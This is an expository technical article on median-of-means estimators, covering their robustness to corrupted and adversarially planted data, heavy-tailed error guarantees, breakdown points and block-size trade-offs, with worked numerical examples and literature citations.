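# Median-of-means estimators under adversarial data contamination

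## Averages, medians and corrupted samples

A median-of-means estimator (MoM) estimates an average from data that may contain wrong or planted values. It splits the data into blocks, averages within each block and takes the median of the block averages. A few extreme values can distort the averages of the blocks they fall in, but as long as most blocks contain none, the median stays within the range of the good block averages. *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (Laforgue, Staerman and Clémençon, 2020) credits the idea to Nemirovsky and Yudin in 1983 and, independently, to Jerrum and colleagues in 1986. In machine learning, MoM is mostly used to replace the average loss that a training algorithm is designed to minimize.

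### Loss, risk and the average

A loss function ℓ gives a small value ℓ(f, z) when model f does well on sample z and a large value when it does badly. The risk of a model is its expected loss on a fresh sample Z from the distribution of interest, R(f) = E[ℓ(f, Z)]. Nobody can compute the risk directly, because the distribution is unknown. The usual substitute is the empirical risk, the model's average loss over the n training samples. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the model with the lowest empirical risk.

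Lerasle (2019) points out in *Selected topics on robust statistical learning theory* that the ordinary mean is a case of ERM. If the model is a single number f and the loss is (z − f)², the f with the lowest average loss is the mean of the data, so anything that breaks the mean also breaks the simplest form of ERM.

A single corrupted value can move an average by any amount. The four losses 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 have an average of 0.5. If the 0.9 becomes 100, the average becomes 25.3, and if it becomes a million, the average is about 250,000. Changing one value out of n from a to b moves the average by (b − a)/n, so with a larger n, an attacker only has to pick a larger b to get the same shift. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, notes that the error can be unlimited even when the contamination fraction ε, the share of the n samples that are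 corrupted, is only 1/n.

A single corrupted sample can make ERM choose the wrong model. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.5 on each of 1,000 samples and model B has a loss of 0.8. If an adversary corrupts one sample so that A's loss on it is 900 and B's is 0, A's average loss rises to about 1.4 and B's falls to just under 0.8, so ERM picks B.

Deleting a sample usually does much less harm than inserting one. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* observes that deleting a sample can shift the average far only if the data already contained an extreme value.

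### The median of block averages

MoM takes three steps.

1. Shuffle the n samples and divide them into K blocks of m = n/K samples each. If K does not divide n, drop the few samples left over.
2. Average the values within each block. When the values are a model's losses, these averages are the block losses.
3. Sort the K averages and take the middle one. For even K, de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, take the lower of the two middle values.

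Here is a case small enough to do by hand. A model has the following losses on n = 15 samples, in K = 5 blocks of m = 3:

- Block 1: 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 (average 0.4)
- Block 2: 0.2, 0.2, 1.1 (average 0.5)
- Block 3: 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 (average 0.3)
- Block 4: 0.3, 0.6, 1.8 (average 0.9)
- Block 5: 0.2, 0.5, 1.1 (average 0.6)

The block averages are, in order, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, so MoM gives 0.5. The plain average of all 15 losses is 0.54. An adversary now replaces the last loss in block 1 with 900, then does the same in block 3, then in block 2.

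| Losses replaced by 900 | Averages of blocks 1 to 5 | Plain average | MoM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| One (block 1) | 300.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.9, 0.6 | 60.5 | 0.6 |
| Two (blocks 1 and 3) | 300.1, 0.5, 300.2, 0.9, 0.6 | 120.5 | 0.9 |
| Three (blocks 1, 2 and 3) | 300.1, 300.1, 300.2, 0.9, 0.6 | 180.4 | 300.1 |

With one huge loss, block 1 jumps from the lower half of the ranking to the top, and the median moves up one place to 0.6. With two, the median rises to 0.9, the largest average among the clean blocks (those with no corrupted sample), and can go no higher. Replacing 900 with 900 million would leave the MoM estimates in those two rows unchanged. With a third huge loss, most of the blocks are spoiled, so the median is one of their averages. MoM then does worse than the plain average, 300.1 against 180.4, because the 900 in a spoiled block is divided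 by only 3.

The effect of corrupted samples depends on which blocks they land in as well as how many there are. If all three 900s had fallen in block 1, that block would average 900 and MoM would still give 0.6. The worst case is when each corrupted sample lands in a different block. Even then, the estimate stays within the range of the clean blocks' averages as long as fewer than half the blocks are corrupted.

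The number of blocks, K, can range from 1 to n. With K = 1, MoM is the plain average, which is 0.54 on the clean losses. With K = n, every block holds one sample and MoM is the ordinary median, which is 0.4 on the clean losses and still 0.4 after all three replacements. However, the median estimates something other than the mean. *Robust classification via MOM minimization* (Lecué, Lerasle and Mathieu, 2018) describes MoM as lying between an "unbiased but non robust" mean and a "robust but biased" median. Unbiased means correct on average over repeated draws of clean data.

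The bias comes from skew. Losses often include many small values and a few large ones, and the large ones pull the mean above the median. For example, an exponential distribution with mean 1 has a median of ln 2, about 0.69, and more data will not close the gap. Averaging samples in blocks before taking the median narrows it, because block averages have a more symmetric distribution than single samples. For exponential data, the average of a block of 3 has a median of about 0.89, and the average of a block of 10 has a median of about 0.97.

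This is why Laforgue and colleagues warn against setting K, the number of blocks, too large. Adding blocks lets the estimator tolerate more corrupted samples, but it also makes each block smaller, which moves the estimate away from the mean loss that ERM minimizes.

### Three models of contamination

Any guarantee for MoM depends on what an attacker corrupting the data can see and do. The attacker may be hypothetical, since researchers use one to represent the worst case so that a guarantee also covers accidents such as sensor faults and labelling errors. Three models of the attacker recur in the literature, each giving the attacker more power than the last.

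In the mixture model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964, each sample comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε and from another distribution with probability ε. The attacker chooses only that other distribution. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) allows the attacker to know the clean distribution and the algorithm, but requires the choice to be made before any samples are drawn. The corrupted samples are independent of each other and of the clean ones. Their number is random. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, it averages 50, with a standard deviation of about 7.

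Under **additive contamination**, the number of corrupted samples is fixed at εn, and nothing is assumed about them. They may depend on each other and on the clean samples, so the model covers what Lerasle calls "aggressive" outliers, which an attacker places after looking at the data. Lerasle calls this setting O ∪ I, for outliers and inliers. The attacker chooses the values of the εn corrupted samples but cannot influence which clean samples appear with them, so the clean samples stay independent. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) notes that security researchers call this kind of attack, in which someone inspects a dataset and adds points to it, data poisoning.

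**Adversarial contamination.** Someone draws n clean samples. The attacker inspects all of them and replaces up to εn with anything at all. Other names for this model are strong contamination and, in learning theory, nasty noise. A recent definition, in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026), spells out how much the attacker knows: the parameters of the clean distribution, every clean sample, and the formula of the estimator. In words, the definition that de Juan and Mazuelas use requires that at least (1 − ε)n of the samples reaching the estimator come from the original clean draw. (The inequality printed in their definition points the other way, apparently by a slip.)

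Adversarial and additive contamination differ in how the missing clean samples are selected. De Juan and Mazuelas explain that the selection is random under the additive model, whereas an adversarial attacker picks the samples after seeing their values. The remaining clean samples are then no longer independent, so proofs that rely on independence fail.

The 15 losses show how much an attacker gains by choosing which samples to corrupt. Suppose the attacker wants a poor model to look good, and replaces the 1.8 in block 4 and the 1.1 in block 2 with zeros. The block averages become 0.4, 0.13, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. MoM falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and the plain average from 0.54 to 0.35, yet nothing in the data looks like an outlier. Three of the five blocks are still clean, and this majority keeps the error finite but does not make it small. Two samples picked at random would be the 1.8 and one of the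 two 1.1s only about 2 per cent of the time.

According to de Juan and Mazuelas, earlier analyses of median-of-means for data that are not normally distributed assumed the milder, additive contamination model.

Canonne and colleagues note that the number of samples needed to estimate a mean is of the same order whether or not the attacker can see the data. They found that it does matter when testing whether a normal distribution in many dimensions has mean zero or a mean at least some given distance from zero. In some settings, a test that works with n samples against an attacker who cannot see them needs roughly n^(4/3) against one who can.

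In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) proved that any method which succeeds against an attacker who commits in advance can also succeed against the corresponding attacker who sees the data, if it is given a polynomially larger sample and run on a random subset of it. This suggests that keeping a training set secret is a weak defence. The equivalence holds separately for attackers who only add samples and for those who replace them, so it does not erase the difference between additive and adversarial contamination. The larger sample can still be hard to obtain, since the general bound on its size grows as the fourth power of the original sample size.

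### Bounded and unbounded losses

All the damage in the table came from a loss of 900. Some loss functions cannot produce a value that large. The 0-1 loss of a classifier, for example, is 1 when the predicted label is wrong and 0 when it is right. Its average is the error rate, and a corrupted sample can add at most 1/n to it.

Corruption can do only limited harm to ERM when losses lie between 0 and 1, because replacing εn samples then changes any model's average loss by at most ε. In the worst case, the corruption raises the best model's average loss by ε and lowers a rival's by ε. ERM may then choose the rival, whose average loss on the clean data is up to 2ε higher. With 5 per cent of the samples corrupted, that is at most ten extra errors per hundred predictions.

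Lecué and colleagues get the same 2ε term in the proof of their bound for the 0-1 loss, where it adds to the ordinary sampling error. (The printed theorem puts this term under a square root, unlike the proof.) For linear classifiers with d parameters, the sampling error is of order √(d/n), so the corruption term is small by comparison until the number of corrupted samples reaches the order of √(dn). With 100 parameters and 10,000 samples, that is around 1,000 corrupted samples, ignoring constants.

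*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) studies adversarial contamination when some rule labels every clean sample correctly. It finds that 2ε is the lowest error achievable in general by classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input, and that classifiers that randomise their answers can reduce this to 1.5ε.

Capping the loss also helps within blocks. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), which concerns training on a model's worst losses, limits each loss to a maximum B. Corruption then shifts a block's average by at most B times the corrupted share of that block. A large block with a few bad samples is still usable, whereas without a cap a single bad sample can make the block's average useless.

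Practitioners rarely minimise the 0-1 loss, however, because doing so is computationally intractable. The problem is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, as Lecué and colleagues point out. Training algorithms minimise smoother stand-ins. With labels y = ±1 and a model that outputs a number f(x), whose sign is the predicted label, the common ones are

- the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x));
- the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x)));
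- the squared loss, (y − f(x))².

All of them grow without limit as f(x) moves further to the wrong side.

A dataset that Lecué and colleagues built to defeat linear classifiers shows the size of the effect. It has 600 clean points in two overlapping clouds, one centred at (−1, −1) with label +1 and the other at (1, 1) with label −1. Another 30 points, just under 5 per cent of the total, sit near (24, 8) with label +1. The rule f(x) = −(x₁ + x₂)/2 separates the two clouds as well as any straight line can, but at (24, 8) it outputs −16 where the label is +1. The 0-1 loss there is 1, the logistic loss about 16, the hinge loss 17 and the squared loss 289. Spread over all 630 points, the outliers add 0.05 to the average 0-1 loss, 0.76 to the logistic, 0.81 to the hinge and 13.8 to the squared loss.

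On the clean points, the rule's average hinge loss is about 0.33. With the outliers included, it rises to about 1.13, which is worse than that of a useless model that outputs 0 everywhere and so has a hinge loss of 1 on every point. ERM with the hinge loss would therefore rank the useless model above the good rule. If the outliers were ten times further away, their contribution to the average hinge loss would rise to about 7.7, while their contribution to the average 0-1 loss would stay at 0.05. The median of the block losses is similarly insensitive to the distance, because 30 outliers can corrupt at most 30 blocks, a quarter of the 120 that Lecué and colleagues used on this dataset.

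## The first guarantee, 1983 to 2016: data with heavy tails

MoM was introduced to turn random estimates that were close to the truth most of the time into estimates that were close almost every time. It was not meant to deal with corrupted data.

Nemirovsky and Yudin's book on optimization appeared in Russian in 1979 and in English in 1983, the date most later papers give. Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015), in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators*, trace median-of-means to the pair's work on stochastic optimization, where an algorithm has only noisy measurements of the function it is minimizing.

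Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani (1986), in *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution*, studied structures too numerous to list, such as the matchings of a graph (sets of edges with no endpoint in common). The lecture notes *Sampling Counting* credit them with proving that, for a broad class of such problems, an efficient way to sample the structures almost uniformly gives an efficient way to count them approximately, and vice versa. A count based on random samples is sometimes too inaccurate, but repeating the whole computation and taking the median of the answers makes this much rarer.

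*The space complexity of approximating the frequency moments* (Alon, Matias and Szegedy, 1996) describes how to estimate statistics of a long data stream without storing it. One such statistic is the sum of the squared counts. In the stream a, b, a, c, a the counts are 3, 1 and 1, so the sum is 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. Computing it exactly generally takes a counter for every kind of item. The paper's algorithm instead gives each kind a random sign, +1 or −1, adds up the signs as the items arrive, and squares the total. If a and c get +1 and b gets −1, the total is 3 and its square is 9. Other choices of sign give 1 or 25, and the average over all choices is 11. The algorithm keeps many such totals, averages their squares in groups, and takes the median of the group averages. For a relative error of at most 10 per cent, each group needs 1,600 totals, and the number of groups grows only as log(1/δ),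 where δ is the allowed probability of a larger error. All the randomness comes from the algorithm's choice of signs, so there are no outliers in the usual sense.

### The guarantee for clean data

Suppose the n samples are independent draws from one distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The distribution can be heavy-tailed, as long as its variance is finite. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) gives the proof in three steps.

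1. **One block.** The average of m samples has standard deviation σ/√m. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity lies more than t standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/t². Taking t = 2, a block average misses μ by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most 1/4.
2. **From blocks to the median.** If the median is more than 2σ/√m above μ, then so are at least half of the block averages. The same holds below μ. So the median can miss only if at least K/2 blocks miss.
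3. **Counting the misses.** Blocks have no samples in common, so they miss independently. On average at most K/4 of them miss, and the median fails only if the count is at least K/4 higher than that. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of successes in K independent trials exceeds its expected value by tK or more with probability at most exp(−2t²K). With t = 1/4, that is exp(−K/8).

Since m = n/K, the result is

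|MoM − μ| ≤ 2σ√(K/n) with probability at least 1 − exp(−K/8).

For a confidence level of 1 − δ, K is 8 ln(1/δ), rounded up. If we ignore the rounding, the error is at most σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n). For the plain mean, Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of σ/√(nδ). With n = 10,000, the two bounds are as follows.

| δ | K | MoM | Plain mean, any finite variance | Plain mean, normal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
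| 0.05 | 24 | 0.098σ | 0.045σ | 0.020σ |
| 0.01 | 37 | 0.12σ | 0.10σ | 0.026σ |
| 0.001 | 56 | 0.15σ | 0.32σ | 0.033σ |
| 0.000001 | 111 | 0.21σ | 10σ | 0.049σ |

From 95 per cent confidence to about 99.4 per cent, the plain mean has a better guarantee than median-of-means (MoM). Above that, MoM has the better one. Lowering the failure rate δ from one in a thousand to one in a million multiplies the plain mean's bound by about 32, but the MoM bound by only √2. The MoM bound is sub-Gaussian, meaning it grows as √log(1/δ), as it would for normal data.

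The difference is just as large when the error is fixed and the sample size varies. Under these bounds, an error of at most 0.1σ at δ = 0.000001 requires 100 million samples with the plain mean and about 44,000 with MoM. *Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization* (Liu and Roberts, 2026) applies the same comparison to optimization with noisy function values, the kind of problem that Nemirovsky and Yudin worked on. Its algorithm fits a local model to estimates at many points. These estimates must all be accurate at once, so the failure probability at each point must be small. In the paper's experiments with normal noise, however, MoM and the plain mean performed about equally well.

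### Catoni and the case for high confidence

Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, proved that Chebyshev's bound on the error of the plain mean is nearly exact in the worst case. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.000001, an example is a distribution with standard deviation σ that takes the values 100,000σ or −100,000σ with a total probability of one in ten billion, and is 0 otherwise. About one dataset in a million contains an extreme value, and in that dataset the plain mean is off by 10σ. MoM with 111 blocks gives exactly 0, the true mean, because the extreme value affects only one block.

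This distribution is tailored to the sample size and the confidence level. For any fixed distribution with finite variance, the errors of the mean become normal as n grows, and Catoni suggests this is one reason nobody had noticed the problem. But the effect also appears in less contrived data. In simulations with mixtures of two or three normal distributions and 100 to 2,000 samples, Catoni's own estimator gave confidence intervals up to roughly a quarter narrower than the mean did.

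Catoni's argument for very high confidence comes from model selection, although one-in-a-million confidence is rarely needed for a single average. Suppose someone wants to pick the best 10 parameters out of 100 by comparing estimated losses. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible choices, and a serious error on any of them could lead to the wrong pick. The simplest way to keep the total failure probability at 5 per cent is to divide it equally among the choices, which leaves about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for each. With 10,000 test samples, the error bound at that level is about 0.33σ for MoM and more than 180,000σ for the plain mean.

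Laforgue and colleagues date the revival of interest in MoM to this paper, whose journal version came out in 2012, and to related work by Audibert and Catoni in 2011. The paper was still not about corruption. Catoni warns against confusing its aim, which was to estimate the mean itself, with that of robust statistics, which often estimates a different measure of the centre of the data.

### Why K depends on δ

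Devroye and colleagues prove the MoM guarantee in a different way that needs far fewer blocks. They show that for any L > 1 the median misses by more than 2Lσ/√m with probability at most L^(−K). Taking L = e ≈ 2.718 allows each block's mean a wider margin of error, which it exceeds with probability at most 3.4 per cent. Then K = ln(1/δ) blocks, rounded up, are enough. For δ = 0.001 and n = 10,000, that means 7 blocks instead of 56, and the error bound falls from 0.15σ to 0.14σ because the larger blocks more than make up for the wider margin.

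Their bound grows much faster as δ shrinks if K stays fixed than if K increases. With 7 blocks, the bound at δ = 10⁻⁶ is 0.38σ, against 0.20σ for 14 blocks. At δ = 10⁻¹² it is 2.7σ, against 0.29σ for 28 blocks. Too many blocks also weaken the bound. With 1,000 blocks, it is 0.64σ at δ = 0.001, because each block averages only 10 samples. The user therefore has to choose a confidence level before computing the estimate, and two users who choose different levels can get different estimates from the same data.

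Devroye and colleagues proved that no estimator can avoid this if all we know about the variance is that it is finite. In that case, no single estimator has a sub-Gaussian bound with a fixed constant over a useful range of confidence levels.

Their proof compares two Poisson distributions, which describe counts of rare events. The n samples contain c events on average under the first distribution and many times more under the second. Once the total is known, the samples carry no further information about which distribution produced them. When the total is high, the estimator must usually give a high estimate, or it would fail too often under the second distribution. But the first distribution occasionally produces the same high total. The estimate is then wrong by many times the first distribution's standard error, and this happens more often than a sub-Gaussian bound permits.

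If the variance is known to within a constant factor, a single estimator can work for all confidence levels down to a δ exponentially small in n. Devroye and colleagues build one by computing a MoM confidence interval for each of δ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Starting from the widest interval, they add narrower ones as long as all of them still overlap, then return the midpoint of the overlap. Lugosi and Mendelson also report a result by Minsker and Strawn for distributions with a finite third moment, where plain MoM with on the order of √n blocks works for every δ down to about exp(−c√n), where c is a constant.

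### What the median costs

For small δ, no estimator can guarantee an error below about σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), even on normal data. The constant in the MoM bound, √32, is four times as large as this √2.

Catoni's estimator is nearly optimal. It finds the value θ at which the samples' deviations from θ sum to zero after a function damps the large ones. For n = 10,000, its bound is 0.039σ at δ = 0.001 and 0.054σ at δ = 0.000001, about a quarter of the MoM bounds. However, the basic version needs an upper limit on the variance to set the damping, while MoM needs only K. *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012), which concerns algorithms that repeatedly choose among options with random rewards, notes that Catoni's guarantee also requires a finite variance.

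MoM still works when the variance is infinite, but its error shrinks more slowly as the sample size n grows. If the distribution has a finite moment of order 1.5, for instance, the error shrinks as n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four. Devroye and colleagues showed that no estimator can improve on this rate.

These constants describe worst cases, and the loss is much smaller on well-behaved data. Minsker and Strawn proved that, with a finite third moment and a number of blocks that grows more slowly than √n, the variance of MoM approaches π/2 ≈ 1.57 times that of the plain mean. Its typical error is therefore about 25 per cent larger, and it needs 57 per cent more data to match the mean's precision. With 10,000 samples, MoM has a standard error of 0.0125σ, compared with 0.01σ for the mean, and both are far below the 0.15σ in the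 table.

### From rare values to planted ones

Lugosi and Mendelson (2016), in *Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments*, applied the same reasoning to ERM in linear regression with d parameters and heavy-tailed data. They argue that ERM has only a constant probability of achieving an error of order σ√(d/n), where σ is now the standard deviation of the noise, because a few atypical samples can pull it towards the wrong model. Their alternative, which compares models by medians of block averages, achieves that error with a failure probability that falls exponentially in d.

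The atypical samples in these results were still genuine draws from the distribution, but the proof for the median doesn't use that fact. It requires only that a majority of the block averages land near μ. *Median Method* (Karayel, 2022) gives a computer-checked proof of the general principle that if independent estimates each land in an interval with probability above 1/2, the chance that their median misses it falls exponentially with the number of estimates. In the Chebyshev argument, at most a quarter of the blocks are expected to miss, while the median fails only when half do. This margin lets the median tolerate some blocks that have been deliberately corrupted.

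Suppose corrupted samples spoil 7 of the 56 blocks for n = 10,000, while the other 49 stay clean and independent. The median can miss by more than 0.15σ only if at least 21 of the clean blocks miss by that much. On average, at most about 12 do. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that 21 or more miss is at most 4.4 per cent, however extreme the values in the 7 spoiled blocks are.

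## The breakdown point, 1968 to 2019: how many corrupted samples a median of blocks can absorb

MoM still has a guarantee when 7 of its 56 blocks are corrupted, though a weaker one than on clean data. It has none when 28 are corrupted, because an attacker can then move the median as far as they like. The breakdown point measures how much corruption an attacker needs to do this.

Frank Hampel introduced the term "breakdown point" in his 1968 doctoral thesis. Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, defined it for a sequence of estimators, one for each sample size, using the Prokhorov distance between probability distributions. Two distributions are close in this sense if you can turn one into the other by moving most of the probability slightly and a small share of it any distance.

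David Donoho and Peter Huber published a simpler version in 1983, which needs only a dataset and some counting. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, give it as follows. For an estimator T and a dataset x of n samples,

breakdown point = (1/n) · min{k : sup |T(y) − T(x)| = ∞},

where y ranges over all datasets that differ from x in at most k samples. In words, k is the smallest number of samples that someone has to alter to move the estimate without limit.

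A single corrupted value among n can move the mean arbitrarily far, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n. The median of 15 values is the eighth in order. If seven of them are replaced with huge values, the median is the largest of the eight clean values. Replacing an eighth makes the median itself huge, so its breakdown point is 8/15. As n grows, the median's breakdown point approaches 1/2.

A variant of the definition adds bad samples to the clean ones instead of replacing some of them. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (Lecué and Lerasle, 2017) uses this variant, which gives a breakdown point of 1/(n + 1) for the mean and 1/2 for the median.

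Neither version involves probability, so it does not matter here that the remaining clean samples may not be independent, which was the main difficulty with adversarial contamination.

### Why one half is the limit

Most estimators of a mean are equivariant, which means that if every sample rises by 10, so does the estimate, and if every sample doubles, the estimate doubles. The mean, the median and MoM are all equivariant, and none of them can have a breakdown point above one half, apart from the rounding that gives 8/15 for 15 samples.

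Davies and Gather prove this limit for a broad class of problems. For a single mean, six samples are enough to see why it holds. Suppose the clean values are 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, and consider two attacks:

- Attack A adds 1,000 to the last three values, giving 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1001.5, 1001.8 and 1001.3.
- Attack B subtracts 1,000 from the first three, giving −998.5, −998.2, −998.7, 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3.

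Every value after attack A is exactly 1,000 higher than the matching value after attack B, so an estimator that shifts with the data must give two estimates 1,000 apart. At least one attack therefore moved the estimate by 500 or more from its value on the clean data. Each attack altered only half the samples, and the same reasoning holds for a gap of a million. The argument does not depend on how the estimator responds to scaling.

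The limit depends on the corrupted samples exactly imitating the clean ones. Davies and Gather change one of the planted values from 1.5 + λ to 1.51 + λ, where λ is the size of the shift, so that the two groups no longer match. The plain median still breaks down as λ grows, but they point out that it is easy to devise an equivariant estimator that does not. Such an estimator may look artificial, but they also give a more realistic case. In a dataset that is 99 per cent noise, it may well be possible to find a small set of points lying very close to a straight line.

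An estimator that need not shift along with the data can have a breakdown point of 1, as does the estimator that always returns zero. Davies and Gather also mention a more reasonable example. If the mean is known to lie in a bounded range, the estimate can be confined to that range, and no amount of corruption can then push it to infinity. The average 0-1 loss of a classifier never breaks down in this sense either, because it always lies between 0 and 1.

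### Half the blocks, one sample each

To break MoM, an attacker has to spoil half of the K blocks, and one bad sample is enough to spoil a block. So K/2 well-placed samples, rounded up, are enough. This is about K/(2n) of the n samples, or 1/(2m), which is the product of the breakdown point of an average over m samples, 1/m, and that of the median, 1/2.

For n = 1,000, the numbers are as follows.

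| Blocks (K) | Samples per block (m) | Samples that break MoM | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 5% |
| 200 | 5 | 100 | 10% |
| 500 | 2 | 250 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 50% |

With 100 blocks, MoM withstands any 49 corrupted samples and can break at 50. If MoM takes the lower of the two middle values when K is even, 50 corrupted blocks can drag the estimate down without limit, but pushing it up without limit takes 51. Losses are usually nonnegative, so breaking the estimate of one model's average loss takes 51 corrupted samples, while 50 are enough for the difference between two models' losses, which can have either sign.

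Using more blocks weakens the guarantee on clean data. With n = 1,000 samples, going from K = 10 blocks to 100 raises the number of corrupted samples needed to break the estimator from 5 to 50, but it also raises the clean-data error bound, 2σ√(K/n), from 0.2σ to 0.63σ.

The number of samples an attacker must corrupt to break the estimator depends only on K, so if K stays fixed as the dataset grows, the tolerated fraction shrinks towards zero. A user who wants a failure probability of δ = 0.001 and follows the rule K = 8 ln(1/δ) gets 56 blocks for any n. That estimator can break at 28 corrupted samples, which is 0.28 per cent of 10,000 samples but less than 0.003 per cent of a million. Choosing K only to achieve a given failure probability therefore gives very little protection against an attacker who can corrupt a fixed share of a large dataset.

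### The largest block that tolerates a given fraction

Someone who expects a contamination fraction of ε has to run the calculation the other way. There may be εn corrupted samples, each in a different block, and they must spoil fewer than half the blocks. So

K > 2εn, or equivalently m < 1/(2ε).

At ε = 1 per cent, blocks can hold up to 49 samples. At 5 per cent they can hold up to 9, at 10 per cent 4, and at 20 per cent 2. From 25 per cent upwards, m must be less than 2, so blocks of equal size hold one sample each and MoM is the plain median.

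The limit on the block size m does not depend on the sample size n, so a larger dataset allows more blocks but not bigger ones. This matters for skewed data, where small blocks bias the estimate. With exponential losses, making the blocks small enough to tolerate 5 per cent contamination makes the estimate about 4 per cent too low on clean data. The estimate is 16 per cent too low if the blocks are sized for 20 per cent contamination, and 31 per cent too low if they are sized for 25 per cent.

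Theorems about MoM often require ε to be below one half. This condition guarantees only that some choice of K keeps a majority of the blocks clean, and that choice may have to be K = n. A particular K can still be unsafe. With n = 1,000, K = 100 and ε = 10 per cent, the condition holds comfortably, yet the attacker can corrupt 100 samples and needs only 50, one in each of 50 blocks, to break the estimator.

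MoM's error can be large even below the breakdown point. Suppose the data are normal, and 49 of the 100 blocks, chosen without looking at the data, each contain one enormous value. MoM then returns the second-largest of the 51 clean block averages, which is typically about 0.6σ above the true mean, or roughly 15 times MoM's standard error on clean data. An attacker who chose the 49 blocks after looking at their averages could cause a larger error. Proven error bounds also grow as ε approaches one half, even with a suitable K.

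Davies and Gather defend the all-or-nothing definition. They argue that replacing infinity with some large number would sacrifice its simplicity, and that the infinite version reflects how the mean and the median behave in finite samples. For MoM, it reflects the number of corrupted blocks but not the accuracy of the clean ones.

### Blocks drawn at random

The count of K/2 assumes that the attacker can put each corrupted sample in a different block. If the user shuffles the data after the attack in a way the attacker cannot predict, some corrupted samples will land in the same block, so the attacker will corrupt fewer blocks with the same number of samples.

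In the example with 1,000 samples and 100 blocks, 50 corrupted samples spoil only about 40 blocks on average after a shuffle. The estimator breaks only if all 50 land in different blocks, which happens in about one shuffle in a million. With worst-case placement, the same 50 samples always break it.

A block of m samples is clean with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m, so the user can expect a majority of clean blocks as long as

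(1 − ε)^m > 1/2.

For small ε, this allows m to be up to about 0.69/ε, where the worst case allows 0.5/ε.

| Contamination (ε) | Largest m, worst-case placement | Largest m, random blocks, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49 | 68 |
| 5% | 9 | 13 |
| 10% | 4 | 6 |
| 20% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 1 | 2 |
| 30% | 1 | 1 |

The gain is modest and holds only on average. At ε = 5 per cent and m = 13, a block is clean with a probability of only 51.3 per cent. With 1,000 samples there are 76 blocks, and most of them are clean in a little over half of all shuffles. With 100,000 samples there are 7,692 blocks, the proportion of clean ones varies much less, and a clean majority is almost certain. For small datasets, it is therefore safer to stay well below the limits in the right-hand column.

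Brunet-Saumard, Genetay and Saumard (2020), in *K-bMOM*, avoid the shortage of blocks by drawing them with replacement, so the same sample can appear in several blocks and the number of blocks is no longer limited to n/m. They developed the method for clustering, where a small block may contain no sample from one of the clusters, so it helps to have blocks that are both large and numerous.

They proved that, as the number of blocks grows, the breakdown point of this version approaches 1 − 2^(−1/m). For blocks of 10 this is 6.7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for ordinary MoM. With a finite number of blocks, the probability that corrupted samples can push the estimate to infinity is at most

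exp(−2K((1 − ε)^m − 1/2)²).

The number of blocks needed rises sharply near the limit. At ε = 5 per cent, bringing the bound down to one in a thousand takes 355 blocks of 10 samples each, or about 19,400 blocks of 13.

Drawing with replacement also has drawbacks. A single corrupted sample can enter many blocks. Brunet-Saumard and colleagues show that, with the same number of blocks, the breakdown point is no higher than in ordinary MoM and may be lower. Blocks that share samples are also not independent, so the Hoeffding argument behind MoM's error bound does not carry over directly. They leave open whether this version has a sub-Gaussian error bound.

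This depends on when the attacker acts and what they know. If the blocks follow the order in which the data arrived, or the attacker can reproduce the random numbers used for the shuffle, the attacker can again place corrupted samples in the worst-case arrangement, and the stricter condition m < 1/(2ε) applies.

### The same count for tournaments

Samples are often vectors, which have no obvious middle value. Lugosi and Mendelson's *Sub-Gaussian estimators of the mean of a random vector* (2017) therefore uses a median-of-means tournament, which compares candidate values for the mean using the block averages. For one-dimensional data, the tournament gives the same result as MoM.

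In *The breakdown point of the median of means tournament*, Rodriguez and Valdora (2019) calculated what fraction of corrupted samples the tournament tolerates. Cholaquidis, Joly and Moreno (2024) report the result in *GROS* as ⌊(K − 1)/2⌋/n, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The formula does not depend on the dimension of the data, because one bad vector spoils one block, just as one bad number does.

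For K = 100, the formula gives 49 samples and the count above gave 50, because 49 is the most that the estimator is sure to withstand and 50 is the fewest that can break it. Papers differ on which of these numbers they call the breakdown point, and some mix the two, but the discrepancy is never more than one sample. Cholaquidis and colleagues define it as the most that an estimator withstands, but the value they state for their own method, ⌈K/2⌉/n, is the fewest that break it. Brunet-Saumard and colleagues give ⌊K/2⌋/n for MoM, which is the most it withstands when K is odd and the fewest that break it when K is even.

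Cholaquidis and colleagues' method extends the idea to any kind of estimate for which a distance can be defined, such as a set of cluster centres or the outline of a region. It computes one estimate per block, then finds the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of these estimates.

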